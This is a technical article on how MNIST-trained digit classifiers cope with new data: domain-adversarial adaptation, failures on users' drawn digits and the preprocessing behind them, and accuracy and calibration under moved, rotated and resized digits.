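An ordinary convolutional network has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a digit classifier, which turns the features into a score for each of the ten digits. Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier, which uses the same features to predict which collection the image came from.

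1. Take 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images, and compute the features of all 128.
2. Compute the digit loss $L_y$ on the source images only, since the target images have no labels.
3. Compute the collection loss $L_d$ on all 128 images. It is large when the second classifier guesses the wrong collection.
4. Adjust the digit classifier to lower $L_y$ and the second classifier to lower $L_d$, both in the usual way.
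5. Adjust the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and *raise* $L_d$.

For the weights $\theta_f$ of the feature extractor, with step size $\epsilon$, the fifth step is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The method depends on the second minus sign, which trains the extractor to make the collections harder for the second classifier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues implement it by inserting a layer between the extractor and the second classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the network can be trained with standard software.

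The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the extractor works against the second classifier. It rises from 0 to almost 1 according to $\lambda_p = 2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. The gradual increase keeps the extractor from reacting to a second classifier that has not yet learned anything.

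If training succeeds, the features can no longer be used to tell where an image came from, but they still separate the source images by digit. A theoretical bound on target error gives reason to hope that the digit classifier will then work on the target too. The second classifier is not needed after training.

| Source → target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled target images |
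|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer fonts → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| MNIST → SVHN | about 25% | no improvement | 92.2% |

The method closes just over half of the gap for MNIST-M and four fifths of it for the computer fonts. When the classifier is trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the method closes 43% of the gap, but the classifier still misreads a quarter of the digits. The method fails in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy falls most. Ganin and colleagues suggest that it fails because the two collections' features are sharply separated.

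Tzeng and colleagues changed the design by giving each collection its own feature extractor. They train the source extractor first and freeze it. The target extractor starts as a copy and learns to produce features that a second classifier classifies as source features. This brought accuracy to 89.4% from MNIST to USPS, 90.1% from USPS to MNIST and 76.0% from SVHN to MNIST. Gradient reversal reached 77.1%, 73.0% and 73.9% in the same comparison. The 73.9% is copied from Ganin and colleagues, whose unadapted network scored 5 points lower than Tzeng and colleagues' did, so gradient reversal gained more on that pair (19 points against 16).

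Adaptation can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on the digits it was first trained on. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) repeated Tzeng's method on all six source-target pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Accuracy on the target collection improved in five pairings, significantly in four of them. However, the models first trained on SVHN lost a lot of accuracy on SVHN, which matters if a classifier will be used on both kinds of image.

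### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training on more source collections helps, but labeling a few target images often helps more. *GALA* (2025) covers MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS, SVHN and synthetic digits, using each in turn as the target and the other four as sources. Without target labels, a LeNet scored 90.5% on MNIST and 88.7% on USPS but only about 63% on MNIST-M and on SVHN. Labeling a random 1% of the target images raised accuracy to 82.0% on MNIST-M, 97.0% on USPS and 72.0% on SVHN.

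Kim and colleagues studied the case where even unlabelled target images are scarce. Their method is designed for several sources, but each digit experiment has only one, so they imitate several by drawing ten random subsamples from it. They train a simple classifier on each subsample and use a weighted average of the ten classifiers' probabilities as a provisional label for each target image. The final classifier then trains against a worst case in which, within limits, the weights shift towards whichever of the ten it fits worst and the image's features shift in the direction that raises the loss. The ten classifiers can also come from an existing adaptation method such as STAR, which gave the best results.

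| Method and unlabelled target images per digit | SVHN → MNIST | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Domain-adversarial, 100 | 66.0% | 82.0% | 74.8% |
| Domain-adversarial, 10 | 61.2% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| Kim's method with STAR, 100 | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Kim's method with STAR, 10 | 91.3% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| The same, tuned without target labels, 10 | 85.1% | 90.5% | 87.6% |

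These gains are much larger than those of 2015 and 2017 for SVHN to MNIST and for MNIST to USPS. For USPS to MNIST, they are about the same as the 33 points Tzeng and colleagues gained. Most of the table isn't fully unsupervised, however, because Kim and colleagues used ten labelled target images per digit to choose the settings of every adaptation method, except in the last row. Someone with those 100 labelled images could also train on them, but the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained that way.

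The improvement from SVHN to MNIST is also surprisingly large. The unadapted model scored 59.6%, while the method reached 92.0% with 100 images per digit, even with simple classifiers in place of STAR. Those classifiers still use features from a source-trained network. Training on provisional labels can amplify a correct majority, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell noticeably when they removed both worst-case adjustments. A reproduction by another group would still be useful.

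### What a drop between collections can show

None of the comparisons with USPS, SVHN or ARDIS identifies why accuracy falls. The writers, century, pens, camera and image cleaning all differ between MNIST and ARDIS. A 40-point drop in accuracy shows that the classifier depends on at least one of these, but the drop could come from the shapes of the digits or from their placement in the frame.

MNIST-M comes much closer to a controlled experiment. Its digits have the same writers, shapes and positions as MNIST's, so the fall in accuracy to 52.3% must come from the blending, though this removes the constant colour of both the background and the strokes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that full-colour images like these have zero probability under MNIST, so the training data had no examples like them for the network to learn from. The paper still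 takes successful adaptation between the two datasets as evidence that some set of features works for both.

### When matched features belong to different digits

Adaptation needs images from the new source, and using too few can lower accuracy. With ten unlabelled images per digit, domain-adversarial training from USPS to MNIST scored 51.1%, compared with 60.4% for the unadapted network, though both figures have spreads of 5 to 6 points. MK-MMD, which also matches features, scored 32.1%.

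A deeper problem is that the second classifier only checks whether the two sets of features look alike as a whole, so the features of target threes may not match those of source threes. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane. The source points lie at the upper left (class 1) and lower right (class 0), and the target points at the upper right (class 1) and lower left (class 0). If the extractor keeps only the height of each point, the source and target features match perfectly, and the rule "high means class 1" is correct for both. If it keeps only the horizontal position, the features match just as well and "left means class 1" is correct for every source point, but it is wrong for every target point. No method can tell which extractor is the right one without target labels. The paper argues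 that MNIST-M avoids this problem because aligning its features with the source features automatically aligns the labels, which makes it an unusually favourable test of the method.

Matching source and target features is certain to cause errors if the digits occur with different frequencies in the two collections. Suppose, for illustration, that ones make up 20% of source images but only 10% of target images. A classifier that is perfect on the source labels 20% of source images "1", and if the feature distributions match exactly, it labels 20% of target images "1" too. At least half of those target labels are wrong, so the target error rate is at least 10%, and better matching can't lower that minimum.

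*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) tested small networks on telling two digits apart and averaged the results over all 45 pairs. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of the two collections more alike, raised accuracy from 77.9% to 83.9%. When one digit of each pair was rare in MNIST, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with this method than with no adaptation. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), which used MNIST, USPS and SVHN, target accuracy first rose and then declined as the feature matching continued. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (2021) found a similar decline from SVHN to MNIST. Target accuracy fell while the features grew steadily more alike and source accuracy levelled off.

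One remedy is to estimate how often each digit occurs in the target and weight the source images to match. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, added such weights to existing methods and reported large improvements when the frequencies differed a lot between collections. Their guarantee assumes that, within each digit, some set of features has the same distribution in both collections. Checking that assumption requires labelled target images, as does detecting a drop in accuracy.

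## Digits drawn by users on screens and paper

People who train a classifier on MNIST often try it on their own handwriting, and programmers' forums contain many complaints about the results. A network that correctly classifies at least 98% of the MNIST test images misclassifies digits that its owner draws with a mouse or photographs on paper. The owner still has the original drawing, so they can convert it to a 28 by 28 image in a different way. If accuracy then changes, the handwriting can't be the reason, because it stayed the same. Comparisons between whole collections, such as MNIST and ARDIS, don't allow this test.

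### Complaints on forums and blogs

*How to convert a JPEG image (from mobile)*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, describes a planned class exercise in which students would write digits on a printed grid, photograph them with a phone and classify them with a convolutional network. The network scored 98.1% on its MNIST training images but never above 60% on the poster's 24 test images. The poster's program turned each test image grey, shrank it to 28 by 28 pixels, inverted it to make the ink bright and erased faint specks. The poster suspected this preprocessing, which is plausible because the program neither cropped each image to the digit nor centred the digit. However, 24 digits are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the network got 14 of them right, its accuracy on many more such digits could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%.

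In *Expanding MNIST digit recognizer outside the MNIST test dataset*, a thread on the forum of the online course fast.ai, the poster tested a network on four digits cropped from a photograph. It gave the same answer for all four, although the poster had reported an accuracy of about 100%. Another user suspected the grey background, but removing it didn't help. The conversion also distorted the digits by stretching rectangular crops into squares, which widened the narrowest crop by almost half relative to its height. The poster later found a bug that stopped the training program after the first iteration of its loop. Fixing the bug and raising the number of filters from 3 to 32 gave good results. The failure was therefore at least partly due to poor training, and the original accuracy figure is doubtful.

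A user called mmmries on the Elixir programming language forum noticed that a drawing demo worked best with fairly small digits in the middle of the drawing box. The published description of MNIST explains why, since its digits were scaled to fit a 20-pixel box and then centred in the image. *MNIST sensitivity to displacement*, a blog post about a canvas for mouse-drawn digits, also attributes poor accuracy to position. In its test, moving MNIST's own test digits one pixel along both axes reduced a simple network's accuracy from 92% to 73%.

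A network can misread a drawn digit even when the image has the right size and brightness. In *Custom image not being classified correctly (MNIST digit recognizer)*, a user's images were already inverted and 28 by 28 pixels, but the network still misread them, and nobody in the thread found the cause. In *Real time Hand digit recognition with OpenCV*, a network with 98% test accuracy was usually wrong on live camera images, and the advice was to process training and test images identically.

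People post these reports when something fails, so the reports can't show how often MNIST-trained classifiers misread drawings. Most include no counts. They are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong.

### Trials with counts

Few trials count a classifier's errors on digits drawn by users, and none from 2025 or 2026 seem to test an MNIST-trained classifier on mouse-drawn, touchscreen or photographed digits. The most informative older trial, in the lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), tested an MNIST-trained convolutional network on digits drawn on an iPad. The network had "great difficulties" with the raw drawings, though the notes give no accuracy figure. Preprocessing the drawings as MNIST's digits were preprocessed brought accuracy to about 90%. The strokes were still much thinner than MNIST's, and after they were thickened with an algorithm that sets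 the line width, the network classified 58 of 60 digits correctly (97%).

Because the handwriting was the same in all three versions, this is good evidence that conversion matters. It is weaker evidence about stroke width, because thickening the strokes corrected only four errors if the 90% also refers to 60 digits, and the notes specify the network only for the last test.

For *A Guide for Testing Your Own Handwritten Digits Using R*, Righart scanned 2,240 digits written by one person. A network trained on MNIST scored about 66% on them, compared with 95% on the MNIST test images. Righart inverted the scan, removed faint pixels and centred each digit by its outline, but did not scale the digits to a standard size. The published code also leaves an image blank if its ink spans fewer than 4 or more than 26 pixels in height or width. This could erase a thin, upright 1 or a digit with a speck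 near the edge of its square. Righart lists incomplete preprocessing, handwriting style and scanner noise as possible causes of the lower accuracy, but the trial can't separate their effects.

*Use of Metric Learning for the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (Pant, Talukder and colleagues, 2022) used 178,334 pen digits from phone numbers on paper forms in Bihar, India. A network trained on MNIST scored 65%, while networks trained on the forms reached about 99%. If errors were independent, 65% accuracy per digit would mean reading a full ten-digit phone number correctly just over 1% of the time.

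Many of these images included pieces of the printed cell border, and imperfectly aligned scans had cut off parts of some digits. Better alignment raised the accuracy of a network trained on the forms from 97.7% to 99.1%, so cropping accounts for some errors. It is unknown how much of the MNIST-trained network's 35% error rate comes from cropping and how much from the writers.

In the same study, a network trained on EMNIST, which draws on the same NIST scans as MNIST, scored only 12% on one version of the form and 15% on the other. Random guessing gives about 10%, so a technical fault seems a more likely cause than unfamiliar handwriting. For example, the training and test images might have had different orientations. The poster in the Julia thread noticed that two software packages loaded MNIST in different orientations.

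### How drawings differ from MNIST images

The table lists the main differences, what each does to the pixels and how to correct it.

| Difference from MNIST | Effect on the pixels | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Digit off centre | Ink falls on pixels where the training digits had other strokes or none | Centre the digit by its ink |
| Digit too large or too small | Strokes move towards or away from the middle, and their width changes | Crop to the digit, then scale it to the 20-pixel box |
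| Thin or thick strokes | Fewer or more pixels carry ink along the same path | Adjust the line width to MNIST's average |
| Hard edges | Values jump from 0 to 255 with no greys between | Draw at high resolution and average when shrinking |
| Dark ink on light paper | The background is near 255 and the ink near 0 | Subtract every value from 255 |
| Uneven lighting | Shadows have intermediate values and look like faint ink | Estimate and subtract the background, then set faint pixels to 0 |
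| Handwriting style rare in the training set | Ink appears where training digits of that class seldom had any | None in preprocessing; the classifier needs examples |

Some of these differences affect each other. Thin strokes, for example, can result from not cropping the image to the digit. Suppose someone draws a digit 100 pixels high with a 10-pixel brush on a canvas of 280 by 280 pixels. Shrinking the whole canvas to 28 by 28 pixels leaves a digit 10 pixels high with strokes 1 pixel wide. Cropping to the digit first and scaling it to a height of 20 pixels gives strokes 2 pixels wide.

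A trial with letters shows that character size can greatly affect accuracy. In *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks*, Grabowski (2023) trained a convolutional network on EMNIST and used it to read capital letters in exam answer boxes. It scored 89% on EMNIST's test images but 44% on the exam letters, which were smaller because students rarely filled the boxes. After training that included shrunken copies of the EMNIST images, it classified 1,872 of 2,285 letters correctly (82%).

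### Centring a 7 by its ink

Two grids of 7 by 7 pixels show how centring works. In the left grid, the digit 7 has eight pixels of full ink (#) and sits in the top left corner. The right grid shows the same digit after centring.

```
   before               after
# # # # . . .       . . . . . . .
. . . # . . .       . . . . . . .
. . # . . . .       . # # # # . .
. . # . . . .       . . . . # . .
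. # . . . . .       . . . # . . .
. . . . . . .       . . . # . . .
. . . . . . .       . . # . . . .
```

Counting rows from the top and columns from the left, the centre of mass before the move is

$$\text{row} = \frac{4\cdot 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5}{8} = 2.25, \qquad \text{column} = \frac{1+2+3+4+4+3+3+2}{8} = 2.75$$

The middle of the grid is row 4, column 4, so the digit should move down 1.75 pixels and right 1.25, which rounds to two down and one right. Seven pixels lose their ink and seven others gain it, so 14 of the 49 pixels change. Only one pixel has ink both before and after. A linear classifier would therefore use almost entirely different weights for the two images, although a person sees the same 7.

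Centring the 7 by its outline moves it down only one row, because it occupies rows 1 to 5. Centring by mass moves it further, because the bar at the top puts the ink's centre of mass above the middle of the outline.

The centre-of-mass calculation also depends on the earlier steps. If the drawing has dark ink on light paper and nobody inverts it, the 41 background pixels count as ink. Their centre of mass is at row 4.34 and column 4.24, which rounds to the middle of the grid, so the program leaves the 7 in its corner. A grey background has a milder effect. If the drawing is correctly inverted but its background is a tenth as bright as the ink, the centre of mass is at row 2.96 and column 3.26, and the program moves the digit down one row instead of two.

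### The half-pixel offset in MNIST

Rounding also matters. A program that always rounded down would move the 7 by one row instead of two, leaving it a row too high. Along each axis, it would place about half of all digits one pixel off, for an average error of half a pixel.

This matches the half-pixel offset that Yadav and Bottou found in MNIST. The test images have the offset too, which would explain why training on correctly centred digits made results on the standard test substantially worse, though they don't report by how much.

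Someone who follows the published description and centres a drawing correctly creates the reverse mismatch, because an MNIST-trained classifier has learned from digits with the offset. How much accuracy this loses on drawn digits is unknown, but the mismatch is easy to avoid by measuring the average centre of mass of the MNIST training images and centring drawings on that point instead of the true middle.

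Some small differences in how digits are prepared have little effect on accuracy. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST has slightly different grey levels from the original and shifts 147 of the 60,000 training digits by one pixel. A LeNet-5 trained on the reconstruction had an error rate of 0.81% on the official test images, compared with 0.82% for one trained on the original.

### Finding the cause of a misread drawing

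Checking the conversion first is cheap, and it avoids blaming handwriting for a programming mistake.

1. View the 28 by 28 image that the classifier actually receives, next to an MNIST digit. A sideways digit, a light background, a missing stroke or a blank image is obvious at this stage.
2. Run a few MNIST test images through the same program. If it misreads those too, the fault lies in the training or in the way the program loads images, as in the fast.ai thread.
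3. Repeat MNIST's preprocessing exactly, in the original order, after inverting the image and cleaning its background. Include the half-pixel offset.
4. Retest the same drawings with the same classifier, and count the errors before and after the change.
5. Ask another person to read the digits that the classifier still gets wrong. If they are clear, compare their shapes with training digits of the same class.

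Any improvement at the fourth step comes from the conversion, because the drawings and the classifier have not changed. If the classifier still misreads clear digits after an exact conversion, the cause is probably a change of writers or writing tools.

*Hello Deep Learning*, an online course, describes building a program to read letters that kept misreading the letter h. The training images lacked the form of h that many Europeans write, which the writer discovered by looking at them after first blaming sloppy handwriting. Grabowski had the same problem with a form of F that looks like a T with an extra bar. Neither more careful writing nor better preprocessing would have helped in either case.

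Drawing tools make it harder to separate the effects of conversion from those of the writer. According to *Open Source Dataset and Deep Learning Models for Online Digit Gesture Recognition* (2017), digits drawn on a touchscreen with a finger or thumb vary more than pen digits and are more often badly formed, probably because people control a pen better. The digits a person draws on a phone may therefore resemble a classifier's training data less than the ones they write on paper.

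*Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (Beaulac and Rosenthal, 2020) presents 13,580 digits by 97 people, who all used the same type of pen. Beaulac and Rosenthal deliberately did not centre or resize the digits, so running one MNIST-trained classifier on them before and after MNIST's preprocessing would measure the effect of that preprocessing. Errors on clear digits after preprocessing would mostly reflect the writers and the pen.

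Correct conversion makes a drawing resemble the training images, but it does not change the classifier's weights, so the classifier is still as sensitive to position, size and stray marks. It fails again when the conversion fails. One speck in the bottom right corner of the example grid would extend the crop from five rows to seven, making the drawn 7 about 14 pixels high in the 20-pixel box instead of 20.

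Grabowski ran into a problem of this kind in the next experiment. A second network located each letter and cropped it tightly, so the letters matched EMNIST's in size and the classifier no longer needed shrunken training images. But the tight crops contained more remnants of the printed table borders, which never appear in EMNIST. The classifier got 1,733 of 2,634 letters right, or 66%, compared with 82% before. The two figures cover somewhat different letters, because the new method also found letters that students had written outside the boxes.

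## Moved, rotated and resized digits

A badly converted drawing can be off centre, tilted and too small at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which difference causes an error. Researchers avoid this problem by moving (translation), turning (rotation) or resizing (scaling) MNIST's own test digits. The writers and the scanner stay the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the alteration. Rotation and scaling also smooth the strokes slightly, because the altered digit's edges rarely line up with the pixel grid.

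### Accuracy by distance, angle and size

The table shows how well three classifiers trained on ordinary MNIST digits recognized altered ones. The figures come from the blog post *MNIST sensitivity to displacement*, from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) and from *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kusari, 2026).

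| Classifier | Alteration of the test digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, blog post | None | 92% |
| | 1 pixel along one axis | about 87% |
| | 1 pixel along both axes | 73% |
| | 2 pixels along both axes | 35% |
| Convolutional, Engstrom and colleagues | None | 99.3% |
| | Random move, up to 3 pixels along each axis | 98.6% |
| | Random rotation, up to 30° | 95.7% |
| | Both at random | 94.2% |
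| Convolutional, Kusari | None | 99.1% |
| | Rotation, up to 20° | 99.2% |
| | Scaled to 75% | 94.4% |
| | Scaled to 50% | 52.9% |

The blog's network appears to connect each pixel directly to each digit's score, which would make it a linear classifier. MNIST's strokes are a few pixels wide, so moving a digit two pixels diagonally puts most of its ink on different weights.

Engstrom's network loses much less accuracy on moved digits, but its design is unusual. Engstrom and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with convolutional ones and then averaged each feature map over the whole image, which discards most of the information about position. LeNet-5 has fully connected layers, so it might lose more accuracy when digits are moved.

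Kusari's rotation result is odd, because the network did slightly better on rotated digits than on upright ones. The same kind of network scored exactly 93.21% on EMNIST letters both with and without rotation. The maximum rotation was 20°, so many of the rotations may have been small, but the test may also have been faulty. Scaling to 75% reduced accuracy on letters to 3.85%, the rate expected from random guessing among 26 letters, while accuracy on digits stayed at 94%. The scaling figures for digits are more plausible but need confirmation. At half size, a digit is at most 10 pixels high and its strokes are about one pixel wide, much like a drawing shrunk without cropping.

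Kusari mainly studies hyperdimensional classifiers, which turn each image into a list of 10,000 values of +1 or −1 and compare it with a similar list for each digit. One version built its list from the position and grey level of every pixel, and scored 95.5% on unaltered digits, 18.3% on rotated ones and 14.9% on digits scaled to 75%. Another used the digit's outline, the directions of its edges, and the position and shape of any holes, such as the two in an 8. It scored 97.7% on unaltered digits and 97.6% on rotated ones, but 92.3% on digits scaled to 75% and 58.2% on those scaled to 50%. Kusari proves that the outline and hole measurements do not change when a shape is moved, rotated or resized. The proof applies to ideal shapes, but in a 10-pixel digit a small hole can fill in completely.

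### Why convolution alone does not give invariance

In a convolutional network, the map of filter responses moves with the digit. If the network added up each map, the totals would be the same wherever the digit was. But most networks downsample the maps, keeping only some of the positions, and end with layers that have separate weights for each position. Both steps can make the output change when the digit moves.

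*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) illustrates the effect of downsampling with a row of seven numbers, which the table below extends to eight. In the table, a filter detects a feature, such as the end of a stroke, at the fourth position, and then the digit moves one pixel to the right.

| Step | Original position | Moved by one pixel | Totals |
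|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second number | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Blur the response instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Then keep every second number | 1 6 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Then set values below 5 to zero | 0 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 6 and 0 |

If a network downsamples without blurring first, a feature disappears when it lands on a position that the network drops. Blurring spreads the feature's response over several positions, so the total response after downsampling no longer depends on where the feature lands. But networks also apply nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero, which can make the total depend on position again. Averaging or blurring before downsampling therefore reduces a network's sensitivity to moved digits but doesn't eliminate it.

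Two rows with the same total can still contribute different amounts to a digit's score if the next layer weights each position differently. Suppose its weights for the four remaining positions are 0, 2, −2 and 0. The blurred and downsampled rows 1 6 1 0 and 0 4 4 0 come from equally strong filter responses, but the first contributes 12 − 2 = 10 to the score and the second contributes 8 − 8 = 0.

LeNet-5 halves the resolution of its feature maps twice, so one step in its last map corresponds to four pixels in the image. Apart from effects at the edges, that map shifts by whole steps only when the digit moves by a multiple of four pixels along each axis, which is one in sixteen possible moves. After such a move the features are intact, but the next layer applies different weights to them because their positions have changed.

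A network that never downsamples and adds up its final maps avoids both problems. If $r(x)$ is the response at position $x$ and the digit moves by $\delta$, then

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

as long as nothing leaves the frame. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without downsampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It was as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at about 80%, and moving the image did not affect its answers. The drawback is that every layer has to process a full-size map.

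On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Azulay and Weiss found that moving or resizing an image by one pixel changed a network's answer up to 30% of the time. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that a one-pixel shift still significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in the best models of that time. Neither figure predicts the error rate on digits, because a small change is more likely to alter an answer chosen from 1,000 similar classes than one chosen from ten, and a representation can change without affecting the answer.

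### What a network learns about position

Since the design of most networks doesn't guarantee invariance, they have to learn it from the training images. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the effects of design and training on MNIST. He placed each digit in a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels and moved it by up to 10 pixels in each direction. For each move $k$ he measured how far the network's output $F$ changed:

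$$d(k) = \frac{\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_0)\rVert}{m}$$

Here $x_0$ is the centred image, $x_k$ is the moved one and $m$ is the median distance between the outputs for images of different digits. A value of 0 means the move did not change the output, and a value of 1 means it changed the output as much as replacing the digit with a different one would.

Kauderer-Abrams trained five network designs, which had one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers, which downsample. Each design was trained once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 moved digits, made up of four randomly moved copies of each of 12,500 originals. All the networks reached 98% to 99% test accuracy. Those trained on moved digits were much less sensitive to translation, even though they had learned from a quarter as many originals. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on moved digits,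 was less sensitive than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits.

The number of layers had no consistent effect in networks trained on centred digits, but more layers helped when the training set contained moved digits. The evidence on filter size conflicts. Kauderer-Abrams found 5-pixel filters less sensitive than 3-pixel ones, while *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021), which used MNIST and CIFAR-10, found that smaller filters tended to produce less sensitive feature maps. That paper also attributes most of a standard network's invariance to its fully connected layers. This is possible even though each weight in those layers applies to one position, because training can give neighbouring positions similar weights.

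An output can change a lot without changing the answer, so $d(k)$ can't be converted into an error rate. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, measured accuracy directly and moved the images much farther. They enlarged each image to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained networks on images in that position, then tested them on the same images anywhere on the canvas. Because the test reused the training images, unfamiliar handwriting could not cause errors.

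Without earlier training, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than random guessing over the canvas as a whole. Most networks were accurate only near the training position. DenseNet-121, in which later layers also receive the output of earlier ones, was the exception and did well on most of the collections. These results don't contradict the 98.6% in the first table, because a digit could move almost three and a half times its image's width on the canvas, but only about a tenth of that image's width in Engstrom's test.

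The canvas experiments also tested whether adding a layer that averages over all positions helps. VGG16 with this layer reached 98% accuracy. ResNet-50, which has such a layer by design, still failed, and its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard pattern. Researchers usually attribute that pattern to downsampling, which is consistent with the example with eight numbers.

Biscione and Bowers then pretrained VGG16 on EMNIST letters that appeared all over the canvas, before training it on MNIST digits at the left edge only. The network now classified 96.8% of the digits correctly across the whole canvas. It had learned something about position in general, since it had not been trained on digits anywhere else.

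This learning required the same letter to appear in many places. In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and confined two letters to each. The training letters covered the whole canvas, but the network recognised each letter only in its own area, and the training didn't help with digits either. Later training can also partly undo this learning. Networks that had reached at least 95% accuracy on images of 3D objects all over the canvas fell to about 80% after further training on the same objects at the left edge.

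Ordinary MNIST training resembles the worst of these conditions, because every digit has its centre of mass at nearly the same point. A network can reduce its training loss almost to zero without learning to classify digits centred elsewhere. Azulay and Weiss found a milder version of this problem in photographs. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and networks were least sensitive to one-pixel shifts in images that resembled their training photographs.

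### Searching for the worst position and angle

A random move or rotation shows how a classifier copes with typical carelessness. Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the worst case. They rotated each digit by an angle $\theta$ around the centre and then moved it by $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ pixels, so that a point at $(u, v)$ ended up at $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = \delta u + u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = \delta v + u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta$$

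Each digit could be rotated by up to 30° in either direction and shifted by up to 3 pixels along each axis. To measure worst-case accuracy, a full search tested each digit with all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts.

| Choice of angle and position | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% |
| One random choice | 94.2% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% |
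| Worst of all 775 | 26.0% |
| Worst translation, no rotation | 89.8% |
| Worst rotation, no translation | 71.0% |

More attempts find more errors because most digits fail only at some settings. If a network misreads a digit at 1 setting in 20, one random choice exposes the weakness 5% of the time, ten choices 40% of the time and a full search always. In general, let $q_i$ be the share of settings at which the network misreads image $i$. The expected accuracy after the worst of $k$ random choices, over $n$ images, is

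$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)^k$$

This falls as $k$ grows, unless every $q_i$ is 0 or 1. If all the digits were equally fragile, with $q_i$ equal to the 5.8% error rate for a single choice, accuracy with ten choices would be 55%. The actual accuracy was 73%, so some digits are much more fragile than others. Engstrom and colleagues found that about a tenth of the correctly classified digits were misclassified at a fifth or more of the settings, while a quarter of the test set was classified correctly at every setting in the search.

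Rotation and translation cause many more errors together than separately. At most 39% of the test images failed under rotation alone or translation alone, and that total assumes no image failed under each separately. Searching over combinations of the two caused errors on 74%, so more than a third of the images failed only when the digit was both rotated and moved.

Following the gradient of the loss, a standard way to find harmful pixel changes, worked poorly here. Accuracy was still 79.8% after 200 steps, so this method found fewer errors than ten random guesses. The loss on an MNIST digit is nearly flat over large ranges of angle and position, so the search has no slope to follow. Training on images with small, deliberately harmful pixel changes didn't protect against rotation and translation either, and a network trained this way scored 1.2% in the full search.

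The 94.2% accuracy for a single random choice is closer to what users' drawings would get than the worst-case figures are, since nobody picks the most harmful of 775 positions for each digit. However, real drawings may not be spread evenly within the limits.

### When a rotated digit becomes a different digit

Moving a digit within the frame doesn't change which digit it is, but rotating it can, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. About a fifth of MNIST's digits are sixes or nines, so if every image were turned upside down, a person who correctly read each digit as it appeared would match at most about 80% of the original labels. At 90°, many sixes and nines could be read as either digit.

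Smaller angles can also cause confusion. Turning some sevens 30° anticlockwise makes the stem upright and the bar slope down to the left, so they look like a 1 with a long flag. But such cases can explain only a small part of the drop to 26%. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the same network on randomly rotated and moved digits, it scored 95.8% in the full search. It could not have scored that high if many digits had become ambiguous within these limits, so most of the digits that the standard network misread could still be identified.

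No such check is available at larger angles, where a fair test would leave out sixes and nines or ask people which digits they see. The same problem affects measures of a classifier's confidence. If a network assigns a 99% probability to 9 when shown an upside-down 6, its answer fits the image, but the test counts it as a confident error.

### Confidence on rotated and moved digits

Most networks turn their ten scores $s_k$ into probabilities, and the highest probability serves as the network's confidence:

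$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Errors on moved digits would do less harm if confidence fell along with accuracy, because a form-reading program could pass the doubtful digits to a person.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on MNIST with a version of LeNet, rotating the digits or moving them sideways by increasing amounts. They compared the plain network with several ways of improving its probabilities:

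- Temperature scaling chooses $T$ on unaltered digits that were held back from training.
- An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that started from different random weights.
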